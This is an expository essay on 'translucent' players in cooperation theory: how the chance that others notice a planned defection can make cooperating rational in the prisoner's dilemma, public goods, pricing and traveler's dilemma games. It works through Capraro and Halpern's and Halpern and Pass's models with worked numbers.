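# Detectable Intent and the Punishment of Defection in Cooperation Theory

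## The prisoner's dilemma when a plan can be noticed

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Game theorists usually assume, often without saying so, that a player can change her plan at the last moment and that nobody will notice until the moves are final. But if others may notice that a player intends to cheat them, and can react before she cheats, then cooperating can be better for her, even with strangers she will never meet again. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied this possibility, and most of them start from the prisoner's dilemma.

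### The game and the case for defecting

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) uses a version in which a player who cooperates gives the other a benefit b at a personal cost c, where b is greater than c. A player who defects gives nothing and bears no cost. The name comes from a story about two arrested accomplices, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker made up the story to explain a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had studied at the Rand Corporation in 1950.

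With b = 3 and c = 1, one player's payoffs look like this:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| She defects | b = 3 | 0 |

In each column, the bottom figure is larger by exactly c, so defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Game theorists therefore say that defection *dominates* cooperation.

A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other, given what a player believes about the others. Suppose she thinks the other player will cooperate with probability β. She expects βb − c if she cooperates and βb if she defects, so her best response is again to defect, whatever the value of β. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Mutual defection is the only one in this game, since any player who cooperates could gain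 c by defecting instead. The dilemma is that two players who reason correctly end up with 0 each, when they could have had b − c each.

### Where the argument needs opaque players

She uses the same β in both expected payoffs, so she implicitly assumes that the other player is just as likely to cooperate when she defects as when she doesn't.

Capraro and Halpern trace the assumption to the textbook definition of a best response, which holds a player's beliefs about the others fixed while she compares her own options. Their replacement uses two beliefs, one about what the others will do if she carries out her *intended strategy* (her plan before any switch) and one about what they will do if she switches from it to another. For an *opaque* player, whose change of plan cannot affect what the others do in the same game, the two beliefs are the same and the argument for defection holds. They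 can differ for a *translucent* player, whose change of plan others may notice before the moves are final. (If others are certain to notice, she is *transparent*.) The dominance argument compares payoffs within a column of the table, but a translucent player who switches to defection may end up in the other column.

In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the economist Bonanno considers a player who believes that the other player will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. Given those beliefs, cooperating is her best choice, so anyone who calls it irrational has to find fault with the beliefs. The usual objection is that the players choose simultaneously, each without knowing the other's choice, so neither choice can influence the other. Bonanno quotes the philosopher William Harper, who treats causal independence as part of the idealization that a payoff table represents.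 That seems right about the table, but it leaves open whether the table accurately describes two people facing each other across a desk, or two companies with talkative directors. In those cases, independence is a factual claim that may be false.

A similar but older argument for cooperating is much more contentious. Suppose the other player is an exact replica of me, so we are bound to make the same choice. My cooperating is then excellent evidence that he will cooperate too, and some philosophers conclude that I should cooperate. Others reply that my choice doesn't cause his, and that I am better off defecting whatever he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both views still have committed defenders. The argument from translucency avoids this dispute because the link between translucent players is causal. One player forms a plan, and the other notices it and reacts.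 Someone who thinks only the effects of a choice should count can therefore accept the argument without abandoning that view.

### Two firms and a leaky boardroom

Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, introduce the idea with an example in which two large firms must each decide whether to sue the other. A firm that sues gains a small reward r, whatever its rival does. A firm that is sued loses a much larger sum p. If neither sues, both get 0, and if both sue, each gets r − p. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which suing is defection. A firm that doesn't sue gives up r and spares its rival a loss of p, so r corresponds to c and p to b.

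Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board before acting. The meetings are private, but the decision leaks with probability ε, and a rival that hears of a coming lawsuit will sue as well.

Take a firm that expects its rival to hold back so long as nothing leaks. If the firm holds back too, it gets 0. Suppose it decides to sue instead. With probability 1 − ε the secret keeps, and the firm collects r. With probability ε the rival finds out and sues, and the firm is left with r − p. Its expected payoff from suing is therefore

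(1 − ε)r + ε(r − p) = r − εp.

Holding back is better when this is less than zero, that is, when pε > r.

If suing brings in $1 million and a suit costs its target $10 million, the break-even chance of a leak is 10 percent. If the directors put the chance at 5 percent, suing is worth $500,000 on average and they should go ahead. If they put it at 20 percent, suing loses $1 million on average. The result depends heavily on the ratio of the two sums. If a suit cost its target only $2 million, the directors would need to think a leak more likely than not before they held back.

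The calculation also assumes that the rival will not sue. A firm that is certain its rival will sue loses nothing if its own plan leaks, so it should sue. A firm that is unsure needs a chance of detection higher than r/p for restraint to be the better choice. Capraro and Halpern's more general condition, αβb ≥ c, makes this precise (their α is the detection probability, here ε).

If both firms reason this way, neither sues and neither punishes anyone. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might benefit from spying on each other for the same reason. The firms' restraint, however, depends on what each believes would happen if a plan to sue leaked. Since neither plans to sue, no such leak occurs, and these beliefs are never tested.

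### What the example needs

The first requirement is a signal of the plan. If ε is zero, the expected payoff from suing is r, and the firms face the textbook prisoner's dilemma again.

The rival must also be able to respond in time. Suppose the board votes on Monday and both firms have to file on Friday without seeing each other's papers. A leak on Wednesday gives the rival two days to prepare a suit of its own, but by Saturday both firms have filed and the rival can no longer respond within this one game.

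For retaliation to deter a lawsuit, the directors planning it must also expect both the leak and the response. Suppose a board wrongly believes its meetings are secure. It votes to sue, the news gets out, the rival sues too, and each firm ends up $9 million worse off than if both had held back. If the board had wrongly believed its room was bugged, it would have held back and the firms would have avoided this loss. Capraro and Halpern make the same point about their own model, where a player's reason to cooperate depends on what the player believes the other would do on noticing a planned defection, not on what the other would actually do.

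### Three other ways to get cooperation

None of this should be confused with the better-known explanations of cooperation, which also involve one player responding to another.

The most familiar way to deter defection is to punish it in later rounds. After each round, the two players play again with probability w. A *trigger strategy* cooperates until the other player defects and then punishes. The harshest version, called GRIM, defects in every round thereafter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to comments that John Nash wrote on a draft of Flood's report. Against GRIM, a player who always cooperates gets b − c in each round, for an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − w). A player who defects now gets b once and can do no better than zero afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good when wb ≥ c.

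Substituting b for p and c for r in the lawsuit condition gives εb > c. The two routes therefore share the same arithmetic, and a 10 percent chance of meeting again deters about as well as a 10 percent chance of a leak. They differ in when the punishment falls. Under GRIM, a player must suffer a defection before the defector is punished, and the threat is empty if there is no next round. If both players know which round will be the last, they will defect in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The leak argument works without a next round. It also lets the intended victim act first, although this helps little in the lawsuit, where a forewarned firm loses $9 million instead of $10 million.

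Cooperation can fail when players move in turn, even if the second player sees exactly what the first has done. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain if both helped with both harvests, but once the farmer whose corn ripens first has received help, he has no selfish reason to return it. The other farmer foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their crops. The last mover has nothing to fear because nobody moves after him. In the boardroom case, each firm is exposed to the other's reaction until the papers are filed, so each has its own reason to cooperate.

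Leaks can also create this asymmetry. In the games of *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (2025), one player may observe what another is doing within the same stage while the other sees nothing in return. The leak reveals the action itself, so the observer can adapt to it as a second mover would, and the observed player cannot take it back.

The last of the three is reputation with third parties. If a player cheats one partner, later partners may hear about it. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) models players who look at a sample of what a new partner did to other people, and whether cooperation is stable depends on what they can see. If they see both sides' actions in each past encounter, cooperation is stable only in dilemmas where the temptation to defect is mild, which in the version with b and c means b is greater than 2c. If they see only how the partner treated people who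 had cooperated, cooperation can be stable in any prisoner's dilemma. To support cooperation, players must be deterred from defecting against cooperators. But when players see both sides' actions, a player who has seen her partner defect against a defector thinks him more likely to defect against her than if she had seen him defect against a cooperator. She cannot make that inference when she sees nothing about how he treated defectors.

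Third parties can learn of plans as well as past actions. Capraro and Halpern give a separate reason to worry about being translucent, which is that people in one's social group may discover an intended defection and think worse of whoever planned it. They build their model around the other reason, retaliation by the opponent in the same game.

### Plans, dispositions and actions

Much depends on whether others observe a player's action, plan or disposition. An *action* is the move a player finally makes, such as filing a lawsuit. A *plan* is what she intends to do in a particular game, and she can still drop it. A *disposition* is a lasting tendency to cooperate or defect under given conditions, such as a company's habit of suing whenever it thinks it can win. Dispositions also raise separate questions about character and commitment.

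Plans are the hardest of these to model because they can change in response to one another. Halpern and Pass considered writing out the leaks as a sequence of moves but decided against it, because a firm might revise its decision on hearing a rumor, and that revision might leak in turn. The process would have no obvious end, and it would be unclear what "intending" to sue means. They ask instead what a player believes the final outcome would be if she switched. This keeps the game small but leaves out how the news travels and how long it takes.

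In *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, Kuhle (2026) models players who each prepare an action and receive a signal of the other's preparation that is right more than half the time. They then go ahead or, if either prefers, start again after a delay that lowers their payoffs. This answers an old objection that nobody can observe a simultaneous move, since an action must happen before anyone can see it. In this model, players observe preparations, which happen before the move. Kuhle shows that when the signals are accurate, delay lowers payoffs only slightly and players make occasional mistakes, play almost always ends in the outcome that is best for both.

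Kuhle's game, however, is the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can settle for a hare alone. A hunter who sees his partner preparing to hunt stag wants to do the same, but a player in the prisoner's dilemma who sees that the other is about to cooperate still gains c by defecting. Kuhle also distinguishes his model from those in which players observe each other's whole strategies. Unlike a visible preparation, a visible strategy can work as a conditional commitment.

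The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention if she would gain by ignoring it. The lawsuit story has this problem, because a board could resolve not to sue, let the resolution leak, and then sue. Halpern and Pass's numbers still hold only if the later change of mind is as likely to leak as an open decision to sue would have been. If the chief executive can change course alone at the last moment, without telling anyone, then ε for that decision is zero and the ordinary argument for defection applies in full.

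## When the risk of being noticed makes cooperation the better choice

In the lawsuit example, each firm was certain that its rival would hold back unless a plan leaked. Few people are that sure of a stranger. In 2015, Capraro and Halpern presented a model at a conference that allows for doubt about the other player and also applies to larger groups and to games with more than two options. They wanted to explain why people in laboratory experiments so often cooperate with anonymous strangers.

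### Beliefs about a switch

Capraro and Halpern write a player's beliefs about the others as a probability μ for each combination of strategies they might use, and they label μ with both the strategy she intended and the one she plays. So μ^(s,s) is what she believes if she goes through with a plan to play s, and μ^(s,s′) is what she believes if she switches to s′. Then s is a best response if, for every alternative s′,

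(expected payoff of s under μ^(s,s)) ≥ (expected payoff of s′ under μ^(s,s′)).

They call a player who meets this condition *translucently rational*. She still cares only about her own money and maximizes how much she expects to get.

The definition lets a player believe almost anything about what would happen if she switched, so it predicts little without restrictions on those beliefs. Capraro and Halpern restrict them by defining a player of *type (α, β, C)*, where C means that she intends to cooperate. If she does, she expects each other player to cooperate with probability β. If she switches to defecting, she thinks that each of them will independently notice with probability α, and that anyone who notices will defect. So her estimate of the probability that a given player cooperates drops from β to (1 − α)β. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.6, it drops from 60 percent to 42 percent. In the model,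 nobody mistakes her for a defector if she sticks to her plan.

The result depends on the player intending to cooperate. A player who intends to defect, and expects the other to cooperate with probability β anyway, would lose c by switching to cooperation and gain nothing unless the other player noticed the switch and rewarded it. So defecting is a best response for her, however high her α. Capraro and Halpern therefore need a reason to think people start out intending to cooperate. They cite experiments by David Rand and his colleagues, in which people who had to decide quickly cooperated more, on average, than people who had to wait.

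### The condition in the prisoner's dilemma

If a player of type (α, β, C) cooperates, she expects βb − c, just as an opaque player would. If she switches to defection, she gets b when the other player still cooperates and 0 otherwise. She expects

(1 − α)βb = βb − αβb.

Cooperating is better when

βb − c > βb − αβb,

and cancelling βb from both sides leaves

αβb > c.

A player who switches from cooperating to defecting saves c for certain. She loses b only if the other player was going to cooperate and also notices her switch, which has probability αβ. Cooperating is therefore better for her when αβb is greater than c, and she is indifferent when they are equal.

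With α = 0.3 and β = 0.6, αβ is 0.18, so b/c must exceed 1/0.18, or about 5.6, for cooperation to be the better choice. Suppose c is 1. If b is 6, she expects 2.6 from cooperating and 2.52 from defecting. If b is 5, she expects 2 from cooperating and 2.1 from defecting, so she should defect.

These requirements are demanding. In the game with b = 3 and c = 1, a player who thinks the other is 60 percent likely to cooperate should cooperate only if she also thinks the chance that he would notice a switch to defection is above about 56 percent. Detection also can't make up for a lack of trust. A player who is certain to be noticed, but who thinks that only one stranger in ten cooperates, should cooperate only if b is more than ten times c, because usually there is no cooperation for her to lose.

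### Larger groups: public goods and price competition

In games other than the prisoner's dilemma, Capraro and Halpern count a player as cooperating if she plays her part in the outcome with the highest total payoff, and as defecting if she plays her part in the Nash equilibrium. They also assume that she expects everyone else to do one or the other. This is a simplification, as they acknowledge, because many people in public goods experiments contribute exactly half.

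In a *public goods game*, each of N players has a dollar and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally, so each dollar contributed returns ρ dollars to every player, where ρ is between 1/N and 1. A player who contributes her dollar loses 1 − ρ, but the group as a whole gains.

A player of type (α, β, C) expects β(N − 1) of the others to contribute. If she contributes too, she expects ρ(1 + β(N − 1)). If she keeps her dollar, she expects 1 + ρ(1 − α)β(N − 1). Contributing is better when

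αβρ(N − 1) > 1 − ρ.

The right-hand side is what she saves by keeping the dollar. On the left, αβ(N − 1) is the number of contributions she expects to lose because others notice, and each is worth ρ to her. With two players, the condition is the same as for the prisoner's dilemma, with ρ as the benefit and 1 − ρ as the cost. Each additional player may also notice and withdraw a contribution.

*Bertrand competition* is a game in which each of N firms names a whole-number price between a floor L and a ceiling H. The firm with the lowest price makes the only sale and earns that price, and firms that tie for lowest split the sale. A firm cooperates by charging H and defects by charging L.

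A firm that charges H earns something only if every rival does the same, so it expects β^(N−1)H/N. It has two tempting alternatives. It can undercut its rivals by charging H − 1, and take the whole market if none of them notices and all of them were going to charge H. Writing γ for (1 − α)β, that is worth γ^(N−1)(H − 1). Or it can charge the floor price, where it is sure to sell something but must share with any rival who is also there. That is worth L(1 − γ^N)/(N(1 − γ)). Cooperating is a best response if neither alternative is worth more. (In their 2014 preprint, Capraro and Halpern wrongly dismissed undercutting as never worthwhile, and the conference version puts it back.)

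The table covers one player in both games as the group grows. She has α = 0.5 and β = 0.6. In the public goods game, ρ is 0.5, so keeping her dollar saves her $0.50. In the other game, prices range from 2 to 100.

| Players | Public goods: expected loss from being noticed | Prices: expected payoff from charging 100 | Prices: best expected payoff from charging less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 30.00 | 29.70 |
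| 4 | 0.45 | 5.40 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.59 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

A player should contribute to the public good in groups of five or more, and keep her price high in groups of seven or fewer. The group sizes differ because one defector does more harm in the pricing game. Someone who keeps a dollar instead of contributing it costs each of the others 50 cents, and the remaining contributions still count. But if one firm cuts its price, a firm still charging 100 earns nothing. The chance that every rival keeps its price high falls from 60 percent with one rival to less than 3 percent with seven.

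The public goods result depends on what stays fixed as the group grows. To keep ρ at 0.5, the experimenter must multiply the pool by 2 for four players and by 4 for eight. If she always doubles the pool, ρ shrinks as people join, and the same player should contribute in a group of three but not in a group of four or more. Capraro and Halpern also keep α the same for every group size, which seems optimistic for large groups, where each person has less reason to watch any one of the others.

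In the pricing game, adding firms can make cooperation the better choice. With α = 0.3 instead of 0.5, the firm should undercut a single rival and hold its price only when there are six or seven firms in all. More rivals make it less likely that all of them hold their prices, but more likely that one of them notices an undercut. Capraro and Halpern prove that a player of any given type will stop cooperating once there are enough firms. They also claim that in any population where every range of α and β is represented, cooperation falls as the number of firms grows, but this doesn't follow from their condition. A player with α = 0.45 and β = 0.9 should undercut one rival but hold her price against two, so whether cooperation falls between two firms and three depends on how many people are like her.

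A higher price floor makes charging it more attractive and does not change the other two payoffs. If the floor in the table rises from 2 to 10, the largest group in which the player should hold her price shrinks from seven firms to four.

### The traveler's dilemma

An airline has damaged two travelers' identical luggage and asks each to claim a whole number of dollars between L and H. If the claims match, both travelers get that amount. If they differ, the traveler with the lower claim gets that claim plus a bonus k, and the other gets the lower claim minus a penalty k. (Capraro and Halpern write b for k, but b here is the benefit in the prisoner's dilemma.) If both plan to claim H, either can gain by claiming H − 1 instead, and the same reasoning applies at each lower amount until both claim L.

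A player of type (α, β, C) who plans to claim H again has two alternatives to consider. Dropping straight to L is no better than claiming H if

k ≤ β(H − L)/(1 − αβ).

Undercutting by a dollar is no better if

k(1 − 2α) ≤ 1 + α(H − L − 1),

which always holds when α is at least ½. For smaller α, Capraro and Halpern print this condition as k ≤ (H − L − 1)/(1 − 2α), but the inequality in their own proof leads to the stricter version given here. The difference matters most for an opaque player. With α = 0, the stricter condition tells her to undercut whenever k is more than 1. That must be right, since she gains k − 1 by undercutting a traveler who claims H.

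Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt ran this game with claims from 180 to 300. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) reports that most people claimed about 300 when k was 5 and about 180 when k was 180. The Nash equilibrium is 180 in both cases.

Translucency offers a natural explanation for the difference. Suppose the other traveler plans to claim 300. With k at 5, a player who claims 299 gains 4 if he doesn't notice. If he does notice and drops to 180, she gets 175 and loses 125. Undercutting is therefore not worthwhile for her if the probability of detection is just over 3 percent or higher. With k at 180, she would gain 179 or lose 300, so undercutting is worthwhile unless that probability is more than 37 percent. The player with α = 0.3 and β = 0.6 should claim 300 for any k up to about 88.

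These calculations include only the player's own bonus and penalty. In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca varied the two travelers' values of k separately. They found that changing a player's own k accounts for the whole effect of changing both at once, which fits the model. They also found that players with a low k claimed less when the other traveler's k was higher. The model can accommodate this only if a player expects less cooperation from someone with more to gain by undercutting her.

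### What the model explains and which rivals explain it too

Capraro and Halpern set out to recover six regularities that experimenters had already reported:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate more when the benefit is larger and less when the cost is larger.
- In the traveler's dilemma, they cooperate less when the bonus and penalty are larger.
- In the public goods game, they contribute more when the marginal return ρ is higher.
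- They also contribute more in larger groups.
- In Bertrand competition, they cooperate less when there are more firms.
- They also cooperate less when the price floor is higher.

The four conditions account for these results, except for the gap over the number of firms. The textbook account fits worst in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, where it predicts that an opaque player who cares only about money never cooperates.

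Capraro and Halpern also consider several other departures from the textbook account. According to Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's theory of *inequity aversion*, people dislike having less than others and, to a smaller degree, having more. In a public goods game, someone who minds being ahead may contribute to match the rest. How much she must mind depends on ρ, not on the number of players, so with ρ fixed the theory makes no clear prediction about group size. Capraro and Halpern could fit Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's more flexible version of the idea to each of the four games separately. They found no single form that fitted all four, though they did not prove that none exists.

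*Quantal response equilibrium*, developed by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, assumes that people make mistakes, but make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is always the mistake, so the theory cannot explain cooperation rates above 50 percent. Capraro, Jillian Jordan and Rand had found a rate close to 80 percent when b was ten times c. Translucency can explain that rate, because a player who correctly expects 80 percent of people to cooperate needs an α of only 12.5 percent for cooperation to be the better choice. Capraro and Halpern also report that each solution concept either of them had previously proposed fails to explain at least one of the six regularities.

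The one remaining rival theory, by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, assumes that people care about their own payoff, the total payoff and the payoff of whoever ends up worst off. Capraro and Halpern concede that this theory also accounts for all six regularities, and that it is hard to distinguish from theirs using social dilemmas alone.

A little algebra shows why. Take someone who puts weight a on the total payoff, weight 1 − a on her own, and no special weight on the worst off. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma costs her c and raises the total by b − c, so she cooperates when

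a(b − c) > (1 − a)c, or ab > c.

That is the translucency condition with a in place of αβ. The same substitution works in the public goods game, where she contributes when aρ(N − 1) > 1 − ρ. A selfish player with α = 0.3 and β = 0.6 will make the same choices in every version of these two games as an opaque player who puts a weight of 0.18 on the common good. An experimenter can't tell from payoffs alone whether a player fears losing the other player's contribution or is glad to make her own.

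To separate the theories, Capraro and Halpern turn to the other reason to worry about translucency, that people in one's social group may find out. They add an observer for each player, who may or may not see what the player does, and let the player's payoff depend on what the observer sees. Their 2019 journal article develops this extension, in which the observer may be a social group or God. The extension lets them apply the idea even when there is no opponent to retaliate. In one such experiment, a person chooses between gaining a sum at a stranger's expense and losing the same sum for the stranger's benefit. Someone with Charness and Rabin's preferences would keep the money or, at most, be indifferent. Capraro found that about one person in six strictly preferred to give it away.

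This is awkward evidence for translucency, however. To explain the sixth of participants who were generous, the theory must assume that they expect their social group's approval and value it. Capraro and Halpern consider it an advantage of their main model that players want only money, but the extension drops that assumption. Nor does anything in the experiment depend on a plan becoming known before the other side moves. Capraro and Halpern do not claim to have found the only explanation, and they expect several factors to contribute to cooperation.

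Further theories also explain the effect of the penalty in the traveler's dilemma. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* derives it from how much a player might come to regret each claim, and *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) derives it by comparing the least that players can get from high and low claims. A good theory should account for the effect, but since several theories do, it lends translucency little support against its rivals.

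### Why would anyone feel noticed in a laboratory?

Capraro and Halpern want to explain experiments in which people interact over computers and never see each other. Players can't read each other's faces, and no one else can leak their plans, so the true probability of detection, α, is zero.

Capraro and Halpern accept this, but reply that people bring their beliefs from daily life into the laboratory. This extends an argument by Rand and his colleagues that people carry over strategies that serve them well elsewhere. In ordinary dealings, others often do sense what we are about to do, so we get used to assuming they can. People then make the same assumption in the laboratory, where it is, in Capraro and Halpern's words, "arguably inappropriate." As indirect support, they cite work suggesting that people overestimate how easily others can read them, and that pictures of watching eyes change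 behavior.

I find the reply plausible as psychology, but it takes away some of the theory's empirical content. An investigator could in principle count the leaks in the boardroom, because ε described the setting. But α describes a habit of mind in the laboratory, and most of the evidence for that habit is the cooperation it is supposed to explain.

The reply also doesn't clearly separate detection from repetition. Capraro and Halpern say that people assume some transparency in daily life partly because it is "a way of taking the future into account" when they will deal with each other again. But a chance of meeting again deters defection in the same mathematical way as a chance of a leak. Someone who has learned that cheating tends to be punished later, and who applies that lesson in the laboratory, will behave as though she had a positive α even if she has never considered whether a stranger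 can sense her plans.

A third possibility is that she doesn't believe in any causal link at all. Daley and Sadowski (2014), in *A Strategic Model of Magical Thinking*, study players who behave as if their expectations about their opponents varied with their own choices. Capraro and Halpern allow that their own model can be read as a version of this idea. They add in its favor that it also explains why people cooperate less once they know the other player's choice, since the other player can then no longer react. A magical thinker would presumably stop cooperating for a similar reason, because her choice could no longer seem to influence the other player's.

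### Two free numbers

Nobody observes α or β directly, and with both free to vary, the model can fit any single choice in the prisoner's dilemma. If a player cooperates, her αβ must have been at least c/b, and some pair of beliefs always meets that requirement because b is greater than c. If she defects, perhaps her α was zero. Capraro and Halpern ask how changes in the game affect the range of beliefs for which cooperation is rational, rather than trying to predict individual choices. They assume only that people's beliefs vary widely enough for such changes to matter. This is a reasonable way to use the model, but it gives only the direction of an effect, not its size.

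The model would be easier to refute if experimenters held one person's beliefs fixed across several games. A player with α = 0.3 and β = 0.6 should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma only if b/c is above 5.6. With ρ at 0.5, she should contribute to a public good only in groups of seven or more. She should claim 300 in Goeree and Holt's game when k is 50 but not when it is 100. Experimenters could ask her for β, infer a range for α from her choices in one game, and check that range against her choices in the others. They would have to ask for β in each game, because people's expectations of strangers may well differ between games.

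Capraro and Halpern offered two predictions that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested. In the traveler's dilemma, cooperation should increase with the gap between the highest and lowest claims, H − L. In Bertrand competition, cooperation should depend on the ratio of the floor to the ceiling, L/H, and should increase with H when the floor and the number of firms are fixed.

The first prediction is easy to test in an experiment. Goeree and Holt's subjects mostly claimed about 180 when k was 180 and the ceiling was 300. If the ceiling were 430, the player with α = 0.3 and β = 0.6 should claim the maximum, because she would lose so much more if an undercut were noticed. The prediction about prices is less straightforward than it looks, because a higher ceiling makes the floor less tempting but also makes an undercut by one a smaller sacrifice. With two firms and a floor of 2, a player with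 α = 0.47 and β = 0.6 should hold her price when the ceiling is 10 and undercut when it is 100. An experiment with several firms would test this prediction more fairly.

No one seems to have tested either prediction directly since. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) notes that experimenters have run the traveler's dilemma with different numbers of available claims, so some of the data may already exist. But comparing separate experiments would mix the effect of the range with differences in subjects, stakes and penalties. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (2025) includes experiments that compare simultaneous and sequential versions of the game, so they test timing rather than range. The literature on the model is small. Capraro and Halpern's 2019 article has seven citations in Scopus, according to an Italian university repository.

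A positive result would still leave room for argument, because *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022) explains high claims without detection. In its learning model, players compare their current claim with others they might have made, and when the set of claims is diverse enough, they can jump to a high one that pays both players more. A wider range of claims might also encourage such jumps.

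Measuring α would be more informative, and Capraro and Halpern call for it, but no direct measurement seems to have appeared, and it is not obvious how to make one. Asking people may not reveal it. A sensible person would say that a stranger at another computer couldn't tell she was about to defect, but if Capraro and Halpern are right, she might still cooperate out of a habit that she would reject on reflection. It would be better to change how exposed people feel, without changing the payoffs or the true chance of detection, and test whether those who feel more exposed cooperate more.

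## What rational players can do if everyone expects to be noticed

Capraro and Halpern's player assumes that a stranger will cooperate with probability β, whatever his reason, such as altruism or a mistake. Suppose instead that she thinks he is as selfish and rational as she is, and that he thinks the same of her. Game theorists call the strategies that remain possible under these beliefs *rationalizable*. For opaque players in the prisoner's dilemma, only defection is rationalizable. Halpern and Pass worked out what changes when players are translucent. To do this, they had to specify precisely what a player thinks would happen if she did something she isn't going to do.

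### States and switches

The model starts with a set of *states of the world*. A state describes one way things might be, including the strategy each player uses and what each player believes. Beliefs are probabilities over states, so a state also specifies what each player believes about the others' beliefs. Every player is certain of her own strategy and beliefs.

Halpern and Pass then use a *closest-state function* f, where f(ω, i, s′) is the state that would replace ω if player i switched to strategy s′. They require only that she plays s′ in the new state, and that nothing changes if she was already playing s′. The other players may do something quite different in the new state, which is the final outcome after everyone has finished reacting.

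The function returns a single state, but it can still handle leaks that happen by chance, because a player can be unsure which state she is in. Take the prisoner's dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1, and two states in which both players cooperate. In one, the other player is watchful and would defect if she switched to defecting, while in the other he is distracted and would keep cooperating. If she thinks he is 40 percent likely to be watchful, she thinks switching would lead to mutual defection with probability 0.4 and to her defecting alone with probability 0.6.

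These probabilities are her *counterfactual belief*. To find it in general, she takes each state she considers possible, moves to the closest state in which she plays s′, and carries the probability across:

P(ω′ if she switches to s′) = the sum of P(ω″) over every ω″ with f(ω″, i, s′) = ω′.

A player is *rational at a state* if she expects at least as much from her current strategy as from any switch, given her counterfactual belief about that switch. In the example, she expects 2 from cooperating and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from switching, so cooperating is rational. If she thought he was only 30 percent likely to be watchful, she would expect 2.1 from switching, and cooperating would be irrational. The condition for cooperating to be rational is αβb ≥ c with β = 1.

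A player can be wrong about what switching would do, because she may not consider the true state possible. Halpern and Pass also allow for a cautious player who imagines doing something reckless and might judge it differently in the reckless mood needed to do it. Their main results hold whether or not the two judgments agree.

### Believing that others would stay rational

Under ordinary *common belief of rationality*, everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone is rational, and so on. When players are translucent, this still allows a player to believe that the other is rational as things stand, but fear that he would act irrationally if she switched strategies.

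Halpern and Pass close the gap with a stronger kind of belief. A player *counterfactually believes* a claim if she is certain that it is true and would still be true if she switched to any other strategy. They then define levels of rationality. A player is rational to level 1 if she is rational, and to level k + 1 if she is rational and counterfactually believes that everyone else is rational to level k. *Common counterfactual belief of rationality* holds when everyone is rational to every level.

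The definition covers a player's beliefs about the other players, but not her beliefs about herself. If cooperating is strictly better for her, switching to defection would be a mistake by her own standards, so she has no reason to consider herself rational in a state where she defects.

The player who may be watchful or distracted can meet this standard. If he is watchful, it is rational for him to defect after her switch, because he now expects her to defect. If he is distracted, he still thinks she is cooperating, and he keeps cooperating because he fears she would notice if he switched. She can therefore cooperate without assuming that he is altruistic or confused, either now or after a switch.

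### Strategies that no belief can justify

To find every strategy that players could use under these assumptions, Halpern and Pass compare best and worst cases. A strategy s is *minimax dominated* if the player has another strategy s′ whose worst payoff is better than the best payoff from s:

min u(s′, others' strategies) > max u(s, others' strategies).

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best payoff from cooperating is b − c and the worst from defecting is 0. Since b is greater than c, cooperation passes the test. Defection still dominates cooperation in the ordinary sense, but unlike this test, ordinary dominance holds the other player's choice fixed.

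A player can find beliefs that justify any strategy that is not minimax dominated. She can expect the others to do whatever suits her best if she keeps to it, and whatever suits her worst if she switches. No beliefs can justify a minimax dominated strategy, because she would gain by switching to some other strategy even if everyone responded in the worst possible way for her.

Players who are confident of each other's rationality can then rule out minimax dominated strategies, since no rational player will use one. Deleting these strategies may make others minimax dominated, so players repeat the process until no more can be deleted. Halpern and Pass prove that the order of deletion does not affect which strategies remain.

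They use a game to show how far this can go. Two players each announce a whole number from 1 to k. Both receive the lower of the two numbers, and if the numbers differ, the player with the higher one gets an extra 0.5. The game is a traveler's dilemma in which the bonus goes to the higher claim.

A player who announces 1 gets at most 1, and any other number yields at least 1.5, so both players delete 1. A player who plans to announce 2 and expects to receive 2 then can't defend her plan by saying that if she raised her number to 3, the other player would notice and drop to 1, leaving her with 1.5, because a rational player would never announce 1. Without that threat, any number above 2 yields at least 2.5, so both players delete 2 as well. They then delete 3 by the same argument, and after k − 1 rounds only k is left.

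Each round requires one more level of belief. A player who announces 2 may be rational herself, but she must think the other player might not be.

### The theorem and its proof

Halpern and Pass's main theorem is that players can use a strategy under common counterfactual belief of rationality exactly when it survives this repeated deletion.

They prove one level at a time that only surviving strategies are possible. Suppose they have shown that players who are rational to level k use only strategies that survive k rounds. A player who is rational to level k + 1 is certain that the others are rational to level k, and would still be certain of this if she switched strategies. So she expects them to use strategies that survive k rounds, whatever she does. If her strategy were minimax dominated when the others are limited to those strategies, she would do better by switching, which contradicts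 her being rational. Her strategy must therefore survive round k + 1.

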